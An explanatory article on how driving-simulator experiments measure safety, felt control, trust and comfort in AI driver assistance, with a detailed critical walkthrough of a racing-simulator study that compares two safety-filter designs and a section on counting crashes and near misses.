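# How driving-simulator experiments measure safety, felt control, trust and comfort in AI driver assistance

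## What these experiments test and how a session runs

Driver-assistance systems in cars warn the driver, brake or steer. Some newer ones use artificial intelligence, meaning that engineers train the software on data or simulated driving instead of writing every rule by hand. Researchers often use a driving simulator to study how people respond to such a system. The simulator has a steering wheel, usually pedals, and a picture of the road, all connected to a computer that calculates how the car would move. Volunteers drive with the system and usually also without it. The computer logs what the car does, and the volunteers answer questions about how the drive felt.

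Four outcomes recur in these experiments. Safety means avoiding events such as crashes, near misses and leaving the road. Felt control, also called the sense of agency, is the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. Trust is the driver's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Comfort is how smooth and free of strain the ride is.

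### Kinds of assistance

The mildest kind of assistance is a warning. A lane-departure warning beeps, or shakes the seat or steering wheel, when the car nears the edge of its lane, and leaves the correction to the driver. Lane-keeping assistance also applies a turning force (a torque) to the wheel, which the driver can follow or overrule. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) distinguish two approaches to lane-keeping assistance in *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, where "haptic" means that the driver feels the assistance through the wheel. Bandwidth assistance acts only when the vehicle passes a set distance from the middle of the lane. One version they built predicted the truck's position 0.6 seconds ahead and applied a constant 1.5 newton metres if the truck was going to be 0.4 metres or more off centre. Continuous assistance pushes towards the lane centre all the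 time, and in their version it pushed harder as the error grew.

Continuous lane keeping is a form of shared control, in which driver and AI act on the steering or pedals at the same time. The driver feels a pull when the two follow different paths, and little when they follow the same one. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* describes a simulator test in which the automation's path stayed fixed on the original lane while the driver changed lanes and came back, so the driver had to work against the wheel throughout the manoeuvre.

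In traded control, control passes back and forth between the driver and the AI, and only one of them has it at any moment. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested a simple version of each arrangement at Delft University of Technology. In their traded-control version, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel took over completely. The automation began to resume control only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

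Cars on the road differ in the same way. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, whereas some other systems switch off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with such systems. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose cars allowed shared control were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free through situations that most people would find unnerving. The lead researcher suggested that having to reactivate a system repeatedly may discourage drivers from stepping in, but said there could be many other reasons. The survey also recorded only what owners said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

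A safety filter is software that watches the driver's inputs and changes them only when they would cause a crash or take the car off the road. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a racing-simulator study with 83 drivers, compared two designs. A last-resort safety filter (LRSF) does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over fully. A human-centered safety filter (HCSF) makes the smallest change to the driver's input that keeps the car safe, so it tends to act earlier and more gently.

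Engineers usually sort driving automation by a different scheme, the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The public-education campaign PAVE describes the levels in plain words in its handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At Level 0 the car offers only warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking. Level 1 features support either steering or speed, and Level 2 features support both at once. At Levels 0 to 2 the person is driving, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. At Levels 3 to 5 the feature drives while it is engaged. The person must take over on request at Level 3 but never has to at Levels 4 and 5, and Level 5 works in all conditions. George and colleagues point out that most driving automation on sale is Level 2, and they designed their experiment around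 a Level 2 system that fails without warning.

The J3016 levels are a poor guide to what assistance feels like. J3016 covers only automation that does part of the driving on a sustained basis, so it excludes lane-keeping assistance, which it treats as a momentary intervention. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) place lane-keeping assistance at Level 1, but they mean a system that keeps the car centred in its lane. The same name evidently covers different systems. Kim and colleagues also object that the scheme has little room for collaboration between human and machine, including haptic shared control. Two Level 2 cars can therefore differ in how they share control with the driver, which is what an experiment on felt control studies.

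### Why researchers measure four outcomes together

A system can do well on one outcome and badly on another. Oh and colleagues give the example of lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but make the car bounce between the lane markings. Some drivers lose confidence in these systems and switch them off, which removes the safety benefit.

For this example they cite the truck study by Roozendaal and colleagues, which supports the general point better than it supports the example of bouncing. Fifteen licensed truck drivers drove a real truck round a test track, once unaided and once with each of three lane-keeping designs. When a tablet task distracted the drivers, all three designs cut lane departures by similar amounts, from an average of 1.02 per stretch of track to between 0.33 and 0.38. But on a satisfaction scale from −2 to +2, drivers gave the simple bandwidth design −0.13 and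 the continuous design +0.45. The researchers suspect that the sudden onset of the torque pulses explains the lower score. Because the experimenter turned the systems on and off, the study could not show whether any driver would have stopped using them.

Unsteadiness may arise when the driver and the system steer against each other. Romano notes in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* that this conflict can cause oscillation and poor lane tracking.

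Drivers switch these systems off less often than they used to, at least in the United States. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) examined nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service and found lane departure warning or prevention switched on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. IIHS attributes the increase to less annoying alerts and to controls that are harder to reach, so a driver may leave a system on because turning it off is a nuisance. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, from the earlier period, reported that the Volvo XC90 already had a use rate of 86%, and its drivers had to go through several steps in a menu to turn the system off.

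British figures look worse, but they measure something different. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,584 car owners in January 2025, and its *Is technology ruining new cars* counts everyone who turned a feature off at least some of the time. For lane-keeping assistance the figure was 42%, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*, and half of those drivers said they did so because it was dangerous, annoying or distracting. A dealership check records only whether the system is on at that moment, so it will miss many people who switch it off now and then.

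### Simulators

The equipment varies widely. For *Right-lateralised lane keeping in young and older British drivers*, researchers attached a gaming wheel to a table, put three pedals on the floor and sat each participant about a metre from a 24-inch screen. *AR DriveSim* lists studies with even simpler set-ups, in which people drove with game controllers. A study by Oh and colleagues used a racing rig with a better wheel and pedals and a curved monitor.

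Simulators at the other end of the range are built around a car. The one in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* was a full cab with a 180-degree view ahead, separate screens for the mirrors and a motor that could twist or vibrate the steering wheel. The simulator in *Can Three-Dimensional Multiple Object Tracking Training Be Used to Improve Simulated Driving* used real car parts and stood on a platform that moved in three axes to imitate acceleration, braking and road texture. George and colleagues instead used a virtual-reality headset to provide a surrounding view, with a steering wheel that could push back against the driver and a base that did not move.

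A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces a real car on a real road. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* describes a scheme that gives one to five points each for the display, the motion and the physical realism of the cabin, for a total between 3 and 15. Critics of the scheme in the same article call such scoring choices more or less arbitrary. Two simulators with the same total may also differ in whether the seat moves. Without motion, a participant can see a swerve, and perhaps feel it in the wheel, but cannot feel it in the body. Simpler simulators also have advantages, and *Texting While Driving*, a review of 67 simulator studies by Voinea, Boboc and colleagues (2023), notes that they are cheaper and easier to move and cause less simulator sickness, a form of nausea.

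### A typical session

The Delft experiment shows how a session usually goes. George and colleagues recruited 24 participants through flyers and through people who had already signed up. That is a fairly ordinary number, as the studies Voinea and colleagues reviewed had between 14 and 134. Participants had to have held a driving licence for at least a year, see well without glasses (the headset left no room for them) and have no history of epilepsy. All were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university's student and research community, and George and colleagues warn against generalising from such a uniform group.

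Each participant gave written consent and then had four practice drives: one unassisted on an empty road, one unassisted in traffic, and one in traffic with each of the two kinds of assistance. Without practice, measurements from the first drives would partly reflect people getting used to the wheel and the headset.

Nine measured drives followed, each about 1.4 kilometres long and lasting just under two minutes. Participants steered the first one unaided as a baseline. The other eight, in random order, used shared control four times and traded control four times. The computer held the speed at 50 kilometres per hour, so participants only had to steer as they overtook slower vehicles on a two-way road. At some point in every assisted drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without an alarm, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant stepped in. The instructions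 had warned participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. This warning was fair, but it probably made them more watchful than the owner of a new car would be.

After each assisted drive, the participant rated seven statements about control, mutual understanding, responsibility, safety and trust. At the end, the participant answered open questions about moments when, for instance, they had or had not felt in control. The session took 90 minutes, including about 14 minutes of measured driving.

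Other experiments change the order. Oh and colleagues, for example, put the assisted drive between two unassisted ones and asked for ratings after each.

### Constructs and measures

One of the seven statements read "I trusted the automated vehicle during the driving task", and participants answered with a number from 1 to 10. Psychologists call the quality they want to study, in this case trust, a construct, and the number that stands for it a measure.

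Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) stress in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers cannot observe trust directly. They can observe its results, such as reliance, which is what a driver does with a system, like leaving it on or looking away from the road. Reliance is an imperfect measure of trust because a driver may leave a system on without trusting it, as the Volvo menus suggest. George and colleagues acknowledge that trust is complex and deserves more than one question, but they asked only one because participants had to answer the full set of questions after every drive.

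The other outcomes are also measured indirectly. Researchers use the number of lane departures to measure safety, and ratings of smoothness or calculations from the car's motion to measure comfort. Trust is harder to interpret because a higher score is not necessarily better. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the given situation. For example, a participant who gave ten out of ten to a system that had just steered toward a motorcyclist would have poorly calibrated trust.

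### Designs and statistical terms

In a within-subjects design, each participant experiences every condition, as in the Delft and truck experiments. In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one, as in the racing study, where separate groups drove with one filter, the other filter, or no filter. The choice of design affects how many participants an experiment needs and what can distort its results.

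A Likert item is a statement that a participant rates on a fixed scale of agreement, for example from 1 to 5. The seven statements in the Delft study were Likert items rated from 1 to 10.

The standard deviation describes how widely values spread around their average. In bell-shaped data, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average. The Delft participants had an average age of 29.2 years with a standard deviation of 3.75, written in papers as 29.2 ± 3.75.

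A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For the satisfaction scores in the truck study, p was 0.001, so if drivers in general liked the three designs equally, differences at least that large would turn up in about one experiment in a thousand. The p-value is not the probability that drivers like the designs equally, and it does not measure how large or important the differences are.

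A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The 24 Delft participants were not a random sample of a larger population, and a confidence interval does not correct for that. If they had been, the interval for that population's average age would run from about 27.6 to 30.8 years.

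## One experiment that measured all four outcomes

Oh and colleagues measured safety, felt control, trust and comfort in the same simulated racing drives. The team, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, presented the study at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2025. Its 83 participants drove in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The researchers measured safety, felt control and comfort by recording what the car did and asking the drivers how it felt, but they measured trust only through the drivers' answers.

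Racing is a stress test for this kind of assistance because speeds are high and margins are small, as d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, an article for Princeton's AI Lab. During ten minutes of ordinary driving, a filter that only prevents crashes might hardly act, which would leave drivers with little to rate. Racers go close to the limit on purpose, which people driving to work usually don't, so the two groups may feel differently about an early correction.

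### How both filters estimate danger

A car in the middle of the track will still leave it if it approaches a hairpin bend too fast for full braking to slow it down in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that seems to break no rule now can make failure unavoidable later. A safety filter therefore has to estimate both where the car is and what it could still do to stay safe.

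Oh and colleagues write x for the state of the car and its surroundings, a set of 133 numbers that includes the car's speed, tyre slip, distance from the edges of the track and the position of the opponent's car. They write u for an input, which consists of steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The safety margin is a number that is positive while the car is on the track and clear of the opponent, and negative once it has failed.

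The value Q(x, u) is then the smallest margin the car would ever reach if it applied input u now and did its best to stay safe afterwards. The safety value function V(x) is the highest Q that any input can achieve from the present state:

V(x) = the maximum of Q(x, u) over all inputs u

The car can still avoid failure if V(x) is zero or more, but if V(x) is negative, the car will fail whatever the driver or the software does.

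Nobody can write down a formula for Q for a realistic racing car, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Software drove the car in the simulator and recorded the margin after each input. Training then adjusted the network until its estimates were consistent from one moment to the next. The value of a state should be roughly the smaller of the current margin and the best value the car can still reach from the next state. A second network, the fallback policy, learned which input keeps the car safest.

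Training took three weeks, mostly because Assetto Corsa runs in real time. A stationary car is safe and provides little useful data, so other driving software first brought the car up to speed, for up to 25 seconds. The training program then often made the car drive badly on purpose. It chose inputs at random or those with the lowest estimated Q, and sometimes held the throttle fully open to imitate people who miss their braking point.

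### The two rules for intervening

The LRSF and the HCSF used the same network for Q, so they judged danger in the same way and differed in what they did about it. Write h for the driver's own input. In simplified form, the LRSF follows a switching rule:

- If Q(x, h) is zero or more, the car receives h unchanged.
- If Q(x, h) is below zero, the car receives the fallback policy's input, and h has no effect.

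The switch replaces all three inputs, including any that were fine, so a driver who steers correctly but brakes too late loses control of the steering as well as the brake. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give another reason why such filters act abruptly. Safety controllers derived from this kind of analysis often push the inputs to their extremes, and switching suddenly between them and an ordinary controller makes the motion jittery.

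The HCSF solves a small optimisation problem at every time step. It looks for the input u that is closest to the driver's input h and also satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ (gamma) is a setting of at least 0 and less than 1. In the study γ was 0.7, so the car had to keep at least 70% of the best safety value it could still achieve. If the driver's own input does that, the car receives it unchanged.

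While V(x) is zero or more, some input always satisfies the condition, because the safest input has a Q equal to V(x), which is at least γV(x). The car then stays in a state with a way out, and the same argument applies at the next step. The proof by Oh and colleagues covers every permitted value of γ, but it assumes that Q is exact, and the network only approximates it.

Engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function constraint. It limits how fast the safety value may shrink. With γ at 0.7, the value can fall to 70% of its present level in one step, to 49% in two and to about 34% in three, so the driver can approach the limit, but only more and more slowly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same setting in terms of the share of the margin that the car may lose in one step. If the car may lose all of it, the filter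 acts only at the boundary. As the permitted share approaches zero, the filter intervenes early and slows the approach.

The working version of the HCSF is less flexible than its formula allows. When the researchers let it search all possible inputs, the safety results were unsatisfactory because the network's estimates contain errors. They therefore had it test 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback policy's input, and apply the one nearest the driver's that met the condition. This gives the smallest change along that line, but a smaller change may exist elsewhere. It also means that a driver who needs only more braking will receive some of the fallback policy's steering.

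### An example: braking too late

Suppose a driver approaches a bend and forgets to brake. For simplicity, this example ignores steering and throttle. Let V be the spare distance, meaning the metres of track that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. Each time step without braking uses 6 metres of spare distance, half braking uses 3 metres, and full braking uses none. The spare distance left after one time step is therefore Q = V − 6(1 − b), where b is the brake setting, from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking.

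The driver starts with 24 metres to spare and never brakes. The table gives the spare distance at the start of each step and the braking each filter then applies, with γ = 0.7 for the HCSF.

| Step | LRSF: spare distance | LRSF: braking | HCSF: spare distance | HCSF: braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 m | 0% | 24.0 m | 0% |
| 2 | 18.0 m | 0% | 18.0 m | 10% |
| 3 | 12.0 m | 0% | 12.6 m | 37% |
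| 4 | 6.0 m | 0% | 8.8 m | 56% |
| 5 | 0.0 m | 100% | 6.2 m | 69% |
| 6 | 0.0 m | 100% | 4.3 m | 78% |

At step 2, for instance, the HCSF has to keep 70% of 18 metres, or 12.6 metres. Without braking, the car would have only 12 metres left, so the filter adds 10% braking, just enough to make up the difference. The LRSF does nothing for four steps, because full braking could still keep the car on the track, and then applies the full brake at once.

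Suppose instead that the driver had not forgotten and was planning to brake fully at step 5, just in time. The LRSF would not have acted, while the HCSF would have braked three times for a driver who did not need it. Earlier intervention makes each correction gentler, but some corrections will be unnecessary, and a skilled driver may resent them. One reason to run the experiment is to find out which kind of interference people mind more, because we cannot work that out from the formulas.

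### Drivers and sessions

Oh and colleagues recruited staff and students at their university through mailing lists, social media and posters, and did not pay them. Twenty-nine participants drove with the HCSF, 29 with the LRSF and 25 with no filter.

The researchers considered earlier driving and gaming experience the most important influence on the results, so they matched the groups on it. Participants rated their experience on a five-point scale from 1 (no real or simulated driving) to 5 (racing real cars), where 2 meant driving but no racing. The averages were 2.17 for the HCSF group, 2.21 for the LRSF group and 2.28 for the unassisted group, and no two groups differed significantly (p > 0.80 for every pair). So most participants were probably ordinary drivers without racing experience. Experience varied somewhat more in the LRSF group, with a standard deviation of 0.86 against 0.54 in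 the HCSF group.

Each person drove three sessions in a car that shared the track with an opponent:

| Session | Length | Assistance | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | None | That they had no assistance |
| 2 | 10 minutes | HCSF, LRSF or none, depending on the group | That they might receive AI assistance |
| 3 | 5 minutes | None | That they had no assistance |

In the first session, the researchers measured how well each person drove before any filter acted, which gave a second check on the matching. In the second, they told everyone the same thing, so the unassisted group also served as a placebo control. In the third, they looked for signs of over-reliance on the filter.

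When either filter intervened, the screen showed a visual cue whose strength depended on the size of the correction, using the same rule for both filters. Drivers could therefore see the corrections as well as notice them in the car's behaviour, so someone who disliked the LRSF may have been reacting partly to a strong cue on the screen.

### The measures

To measure safety, the researchers counted two kinds of failure. They divided the number of times a driver left the track by the length of the session, and the number of collisions by the time the two cars spent less than three metres apart, because the cars could collide only when they were close together. They also reported total failures per minute.

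The measure of control was input modification, the distance between what the driver commanded and what the car received. If h(t) is the driver's input at time t and a(t) is the input after filtering,

input modification = ‖h(t) − a(t)‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance across the three inputs. If the filter changes the steering by 0.3 and the brake by 0.4 but not the throttle, the input modification is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Without a filter it is always zero. Oh and colleagues chose this measure because they regard agency as a matter of degree, so how much a system intervenes matters more to them than whether it does.

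They had two measures of comfort. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a passenger feels it as a lurch. Mathematically it is the size of the third derivative of the car's position p:

jerk = ‖d³p/dt³‖

Input difference is the squared distance between one filtered input and the next:

input difference = ‖a(t) − a(t − 1)‖²

In the braking example, the LRSF goes from no braking to full braking in one step, so the squared input difference is 1. The largest step under the HCSF is from 10% to 37%, which gives a squared difference of about 0.07. Squaring makes one large jump count for much more than several small ones.

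After every session, participants also rated statements on a five-point scale. Each topic had one positive and one negative statement, to help detect careless answers. The statements for felt control were "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted". The researchers subtracted the negative statement's rating from 6 and averaged the result with the positive statement's rating. Someone who gave 4 to the first statement and 3 to the second would score 3.5.

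The researchers measured comfort with statements about a "smooth" or "jerky" drive. They avoided the word "comfortable" because the simulator did not move, so participants could not physically feel the ride, and because they worried that people might confuse "comfortable" with "confident". Other pairs of statements covered confidence in driving safely and satisfaction with the race.

Participants answered questions about the assistant itself only after the second session. These covered trust, with items such as "I trusted the AI Assistant to keep me safe throughout the race", and whether the assistant was predictable, understandable and competent. Answers to the paired statements agreed reasonably well for the core topics and trust, but poorly for predictability.

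The researchers first tested whether scores had changed differently across the groups between the first and second sessions. If they had, the researchers compared the groups within each session, then compared them pair by pair with a test that adjusts for the number of comparisons. They skipped the first step for measures taken only in the second session.

### Safety results

Drivers with the HCSF had almost no failures in the second session. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures in total. They also had fewer failures of both kinds than drivers with the LRSF, but not significantly fewer. Oh and colleagues conclude that the HCSF is "at least as robust" as the LRSF. This conclusion is a little too strong, since a non-significant difference does not show that two filters are equally safe.

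Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and the researchers offer two explanations. One is that, during training, they treated the opponent as part of the surroundings rather than as a rival trying to cause a crash. A filter designed for the worst case would never let the two cars race side by side, because the opponent could swerve at any moment, so overtaking would be impossible. The researchers accept that a filter that permits racing cannot guarantee zero collisions.

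The other explanation is that participants often tried to overtake where racing drivers would not, and went past the opponent so fast that they then left the track. These attempts counted as track departures. The researchers suspect that this lowered the collision count in the first session, and in the unassisted group during the second, which would make the filters' benefit harder to see.

Confidence ratings followed the same pattern as the failures. The HCSF group felt significantly more confident of driving safely than the unassisted group, and their confidence rose significantly more from the first session to the second. They were also more confident than the LRSF group, but not significantly.

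### Felt control results

The HCSF intervened during 30.3% of driving time and the LRSF during 19.7%, but the average input modification was smaller with the HCSF (0.184, compared with 0.305 for the LRSF). Large changes, above 1.0, were also less common with the HCSF. Oh and colleagues interpret these figures to mean that the HCSF made more frequent but much smaller corrections.

How much smaller the HCSF's corrections were depends on what the averages cover, which the paper does not state explicitly. If they include every moment of the session, with a zero whenever the filter was inactive, dividing them by the share of time spent intervening gives a typical correction of about 0.61 for the HCSF and 1.55 for the LRSF. In that case, the HCSF changed the drivers' inputs about 40% less overall, even though it intervened more often.

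Alternatively, the averages might cover only the moments when a filter was intervening. Multiplying each average by the share of time the filter intervened then gives nearly equal overall modification, at about 0.056 (0.303 × 0.184) and 0.060 (0.197 × 0.305). In that case, the HCSF would have spread its interference over more time without reducing the total much.

The first reading seems more likely. The researchers state that the histogram accompanying the figures covers all time steps, and they say when a plot covers only interventions, as one plot of input difference does. An average of 0.305 would also be surprisingly low for interventions by a filter that discards the driver's input, since reversing both throttle and brake from one end of the scale to the other gives a modification of about 2.8. However, the researchers present the two numbers as the size of the interventions, right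 after giving the frequency of interventions, so the other reading remains possible.

The ratings do not depend on this question. In the second session, the HCSF group felt significantly more in control than the LRSF group, and the gap was larger when measured as the change from each person's first-session score. The LRSF group's felt control fell between the two sessions.

Unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings of control, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the HCSF group. The researchers conclude that the HCSF "does not compromise human agency" compared with having no filter. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest loss of agency that the study was too small to detect. The second statement in the pair also complicates the comparison, because a racing car that slides off the track is not doing what its driver wants. Unassisted drivers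 could therefore rate their control lower even though no software interfered.

### Comfort results

On their project page, Oh and colleagues report that average jerk and average input difference were significantly lower with the HCSF than with the LRSF. The jerk finding is more reliable, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the result for input difference was significant. The HCSF did not differ significantly from unassisted driving on either measure.

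Participants' ratings were consistent with the measurements. The HCSF group rated the drive as significantly smoother than the LRSF group did. Unassisted drivers again gave the highest ratings, but the gap between them and the HCSF group was again not significant.

The HCSF contains no rule about smoothness, but the researchers point out that people can turn a wheel or press a pedal only so fast, which makes human input fairly smooth. An output that stays close to the driver's input keeps some of that smoothness. The limit on how fast the safety value may shrink also makes interventions more gradual. The LRSF switches suddenly to a fallback network whose training did not reward smoothness, so part of its poor result may come from this particular network. A last-resort filter with a gentler fallback policy might have scored better, though it would still have had to act late.

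### Trust and satisfaction results

The evidence on trust is the weakest. d'Oleire Uquillas describes the ratings of trust, predictability and competence as trending in favour of the HCSF, a more cautious description than the article gives for felt control. For felt control, the researchers also compared each person's answer with an earlier one. They could not do this for trust because participants rated it only once.

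A high trust rating would be hard to interpret in any case, because the trust items covered safety in general and did not separate staying on the track from avoiding collisions. The HCSF did keep drivers on the track, so trusting it to do that was reasonable, but its protection against collisions was less certain.

The satisfaction results were clearer, with the HCSF group significantly more satisfied than both other groups. However, the items asked about the race ("Overall, I am happy with how the race went"), and leaving the track makes a race go badly. Each failure also sent the car back to a standing start. The HCSF group's advantage over unassisted drivers may therefore come largely from having fewer accidents. Accidents are a weaker explanation for its advantage over the LRSF group, since the two filters had similar failure rates. The HCSF's gentler corrections probably played a larger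 part there.

Lap times did not differ significantly. In the second session, only the HCSF group averaged under three minutes on its final laps, so there is no sign that earlier braking made people slower.

### How the researchers chose γ

The researchers chose γ = 0.7 after trying the HCSF themselves before the study. They found that this value gave a strong sense of control and satisfaction while feeling smooth. All 29 people in the HCSF group then drove with that setting.

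The researchers also tested the setting with an AI driver they had trained to overtake, in place of the human participants. They ran ten versions of the HCSF, with γ from 0 to 0.9, for ten minutes each. As γ rose, the ride became smoother (jerk and input difference fell), but the HCSF changed the driver's commands more (input modification increased).

To find the best compromise, they rescaled each of the three measures to run from 0 to 1 and added them with equal weights. The total was best at γ = 0.7, which matched their own impression. However, this method favours comfort, because two of the three measures are about smoothness and one is about control. Someone who cared more about control would give input modification more weight and might choose a lower γ. An AI driver also cannot report whether a correction felt intrusive, and it does not change its driving out of annoyance.

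The HCSF differs from the LRSF by acting earlier and by staying close to the driver's input when it acts. Setting γ to 0 removes the first difference. The filter then acts only when the driver's input would leave the car with no way to stay safe, as the LRSF does, but it still makes the smallest sufficient change. Oh and colleagues note that this version corresponds to the "smooth least restrictive" filter of Borquez and colleagues. It did not balance control and comfort as well in the test with the AI driver, and no human participants drove with it. The study therefore shows that people preferred the HCSF at γ = 0.7, but not how much of that preference was due to earlier action and how much to smaller changes.

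### Other limitations

The filter's safety record depends on the quality of the learned network. The researchers had to run tests to learn that a restricted search compensated for the network's errors, and another car or track might need a different fix.

The HCSF is also designed only to keep the car safe, not to help the driver complete a good lap. Both filter groups became slower in the third session, when they drove without a filter again. The differences were not significant, but the researchers suspect that the drivers had relied on the filter and learned less. They suggest that future versions could look further ahead and help with strategy as well as safety.

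## Counting crashes and near misses

To measure safety, researchers define an unsafe event, count how often it happens and divide the count by exposure, which is the time, the distance or the number of situations in which the event could have happened. Choices at each step can change which system looks safer.

### Defining the event

*Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* (2024) describes an experiment in which 24 drivers had to swerve around a motorcyclist who pulled out from behind an oncoming car into their lane. The driver and the automation steered together. The researchers compared three strengths of assistance while drivers either watched the road or solved a puzzle on a touchscreen. They counted a crash when the vehicles touched, a near miss when they passed less than 20 centimetres apart (a limit based on the size of a rear-view mirror), and an off-road event when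 the centre of the car left the lane.

One swerve can lead to a crash, a near miss and driving off the road, so the researchers counted only the first of these that applied, in that order. They did this because their simulator could not realistically show what happens after a collision. The drawback is that near misses can be rare simply because crashes are common. When distracted drivers had the weakest assistance, 82% of encounters ended in a crash, which left few that could count as near misses or off-road events.

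### Dividing by exposure

A driver can leave the track at any moment but can hit another car only when one is near, so Oh and colleagues divided track departures by driving time and collisions by time spent near the opponent.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose driver A spends one minute of a ten-minute session near the opponent and hits it once, while driver B spends four minutes of a same-length session near it and hits it twice. B has twice as many collisions per session but half as many per minute of close driving.

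The rate per close minute shows how safely people drive near other cars, but not whether the assistance changes how long they stay there. If a filter halves that rate and also makes drivers bold enough to stay close for twice as long, the number of collisions stays the same.

Resetting the car after a failure also changes exposure. In the racing study, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, and a car that is still picking up speed is unlikely to leave the track again. If a driver fails once per minute at racing speed, and each reset adds ten seconds in which failure is practically impossible, failures come every 70 seconds and the measured rate is 0.86 per minute instead of 1. The measured rate barely changes for a driver who fails only once in ten minutes at racing speed, so resets make bad drivers look slightly better compared with good ones. The opponent may also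 drive away during a reset, leaving less time for a collision.

When researchers stage a hazard, they usually measure exposure as the number of times drivers met it. In the motorcycle experiment, no unassisted driver got through a whole drive safely, while assisted drivers avoided the motorcycle safely in 44% of encounters. The researchers call this an important improvement, but it compares whole drives with single encounters. Even in the best combination, strong assistance with an attentive driver, 72% of encounters were safe. At that rate, if encounters were independent, a driver would get past five motorcycles in a row safely only about 19% of the time (0.72⁵). The assistance may well have helped, but we can't tell from these two figures by how much.

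### Time to collision

Crashes are often too rare to compare, so researchers also use substitute measures that give a value for every drive or encounter. The best known is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if both kept moving as they are. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, traces this measure to work by Hayward in 1972.

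For two vehicles heading straight at each other, it is the gap divided by the sum of their speeds:

time to collision = D / (v₁ + v₂)

Suppose a driver is overtaking at 90 kilometres per hour when an oncoming car doing 70 appears 125 metres ahead in the same lane. The gap closes at 160 kilometres per hour, or 44.4 metres per second, so the time to collision is 125 / 44.4 = 2.8 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to get back into the right-hand lane, the gap shrinks by 67 metres to 58, and the time to collision falls to 1.3 seconds. The cars' paths then no longer cross, so 1.3 seconds is the minimum time to collision for this event. For two vehicles going in the same direction, the calculation uses the difference between their speeds instead of the sum.

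The main weakness of time to collision is that it assumes constant motion. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) states that such measures can become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to each other, which is what people do in an emergency. Time to collision can also miss the danger when one car follows two metres behind another at the same speed. No value can be calculated because the gap is not closing, yet the rear car will hit the one in front if that car brakes hard. The measure also does not reflect how bad the crash would be, since it can be one second at walking pace or at motorway speed.

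The result also depends on how the computer represents the vehicles. Some researchers treat them as points or circles, while the researchers in the motorcycle experiment used rectangles and predicted their movement over the next two seconds. Values from different experiments may not be comparable as a result.

The link between near misses and real crashes is also uncertain. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that countless events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that there is no agreed threshold for danger except at very low values. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can be used to estimate the number of crashes from the most severe near misses, but it relies on assumptions about how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe, which are hard to check.

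### Lane departures and reaction times

Lane departures are common enough to count even in small experiments. In the truck study, distracted drivers without assistance averaged about one per stretch of track. But drifting over the line on an empty road counts as much as drifting into traffic. Researchers also have to separate drifting from deliberate moves such as overtaking.

Reaction time is the delay between the start of a hazard and the driver's response. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, argue that it does not show by itself whether the driver was safe. They tested silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without any alert, by making a self-steering car drift slowly or quickly off a bend. Their main measure was the time left before the car would cross the edge of the lane when the driver took over:

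time left = time available at the start of the failure − reaction time

One of the failures allowed drivers 4.7 seconds, so a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds had 3.2 seconds left. The same reaction time would leave only half a second if a failure allowed two seconds. Drivers also reacted more slowly to milder failures, so a longer average reaction time may only mean that the hazards were less urgent.

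Substitute measures of safety can lead to different conclusions. In *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, drivers who received a collision warning braked significantly later than those who did not, but their minimum time to collision was not much lower. Someone who measured only reaction time would conclude that the warning did harm.

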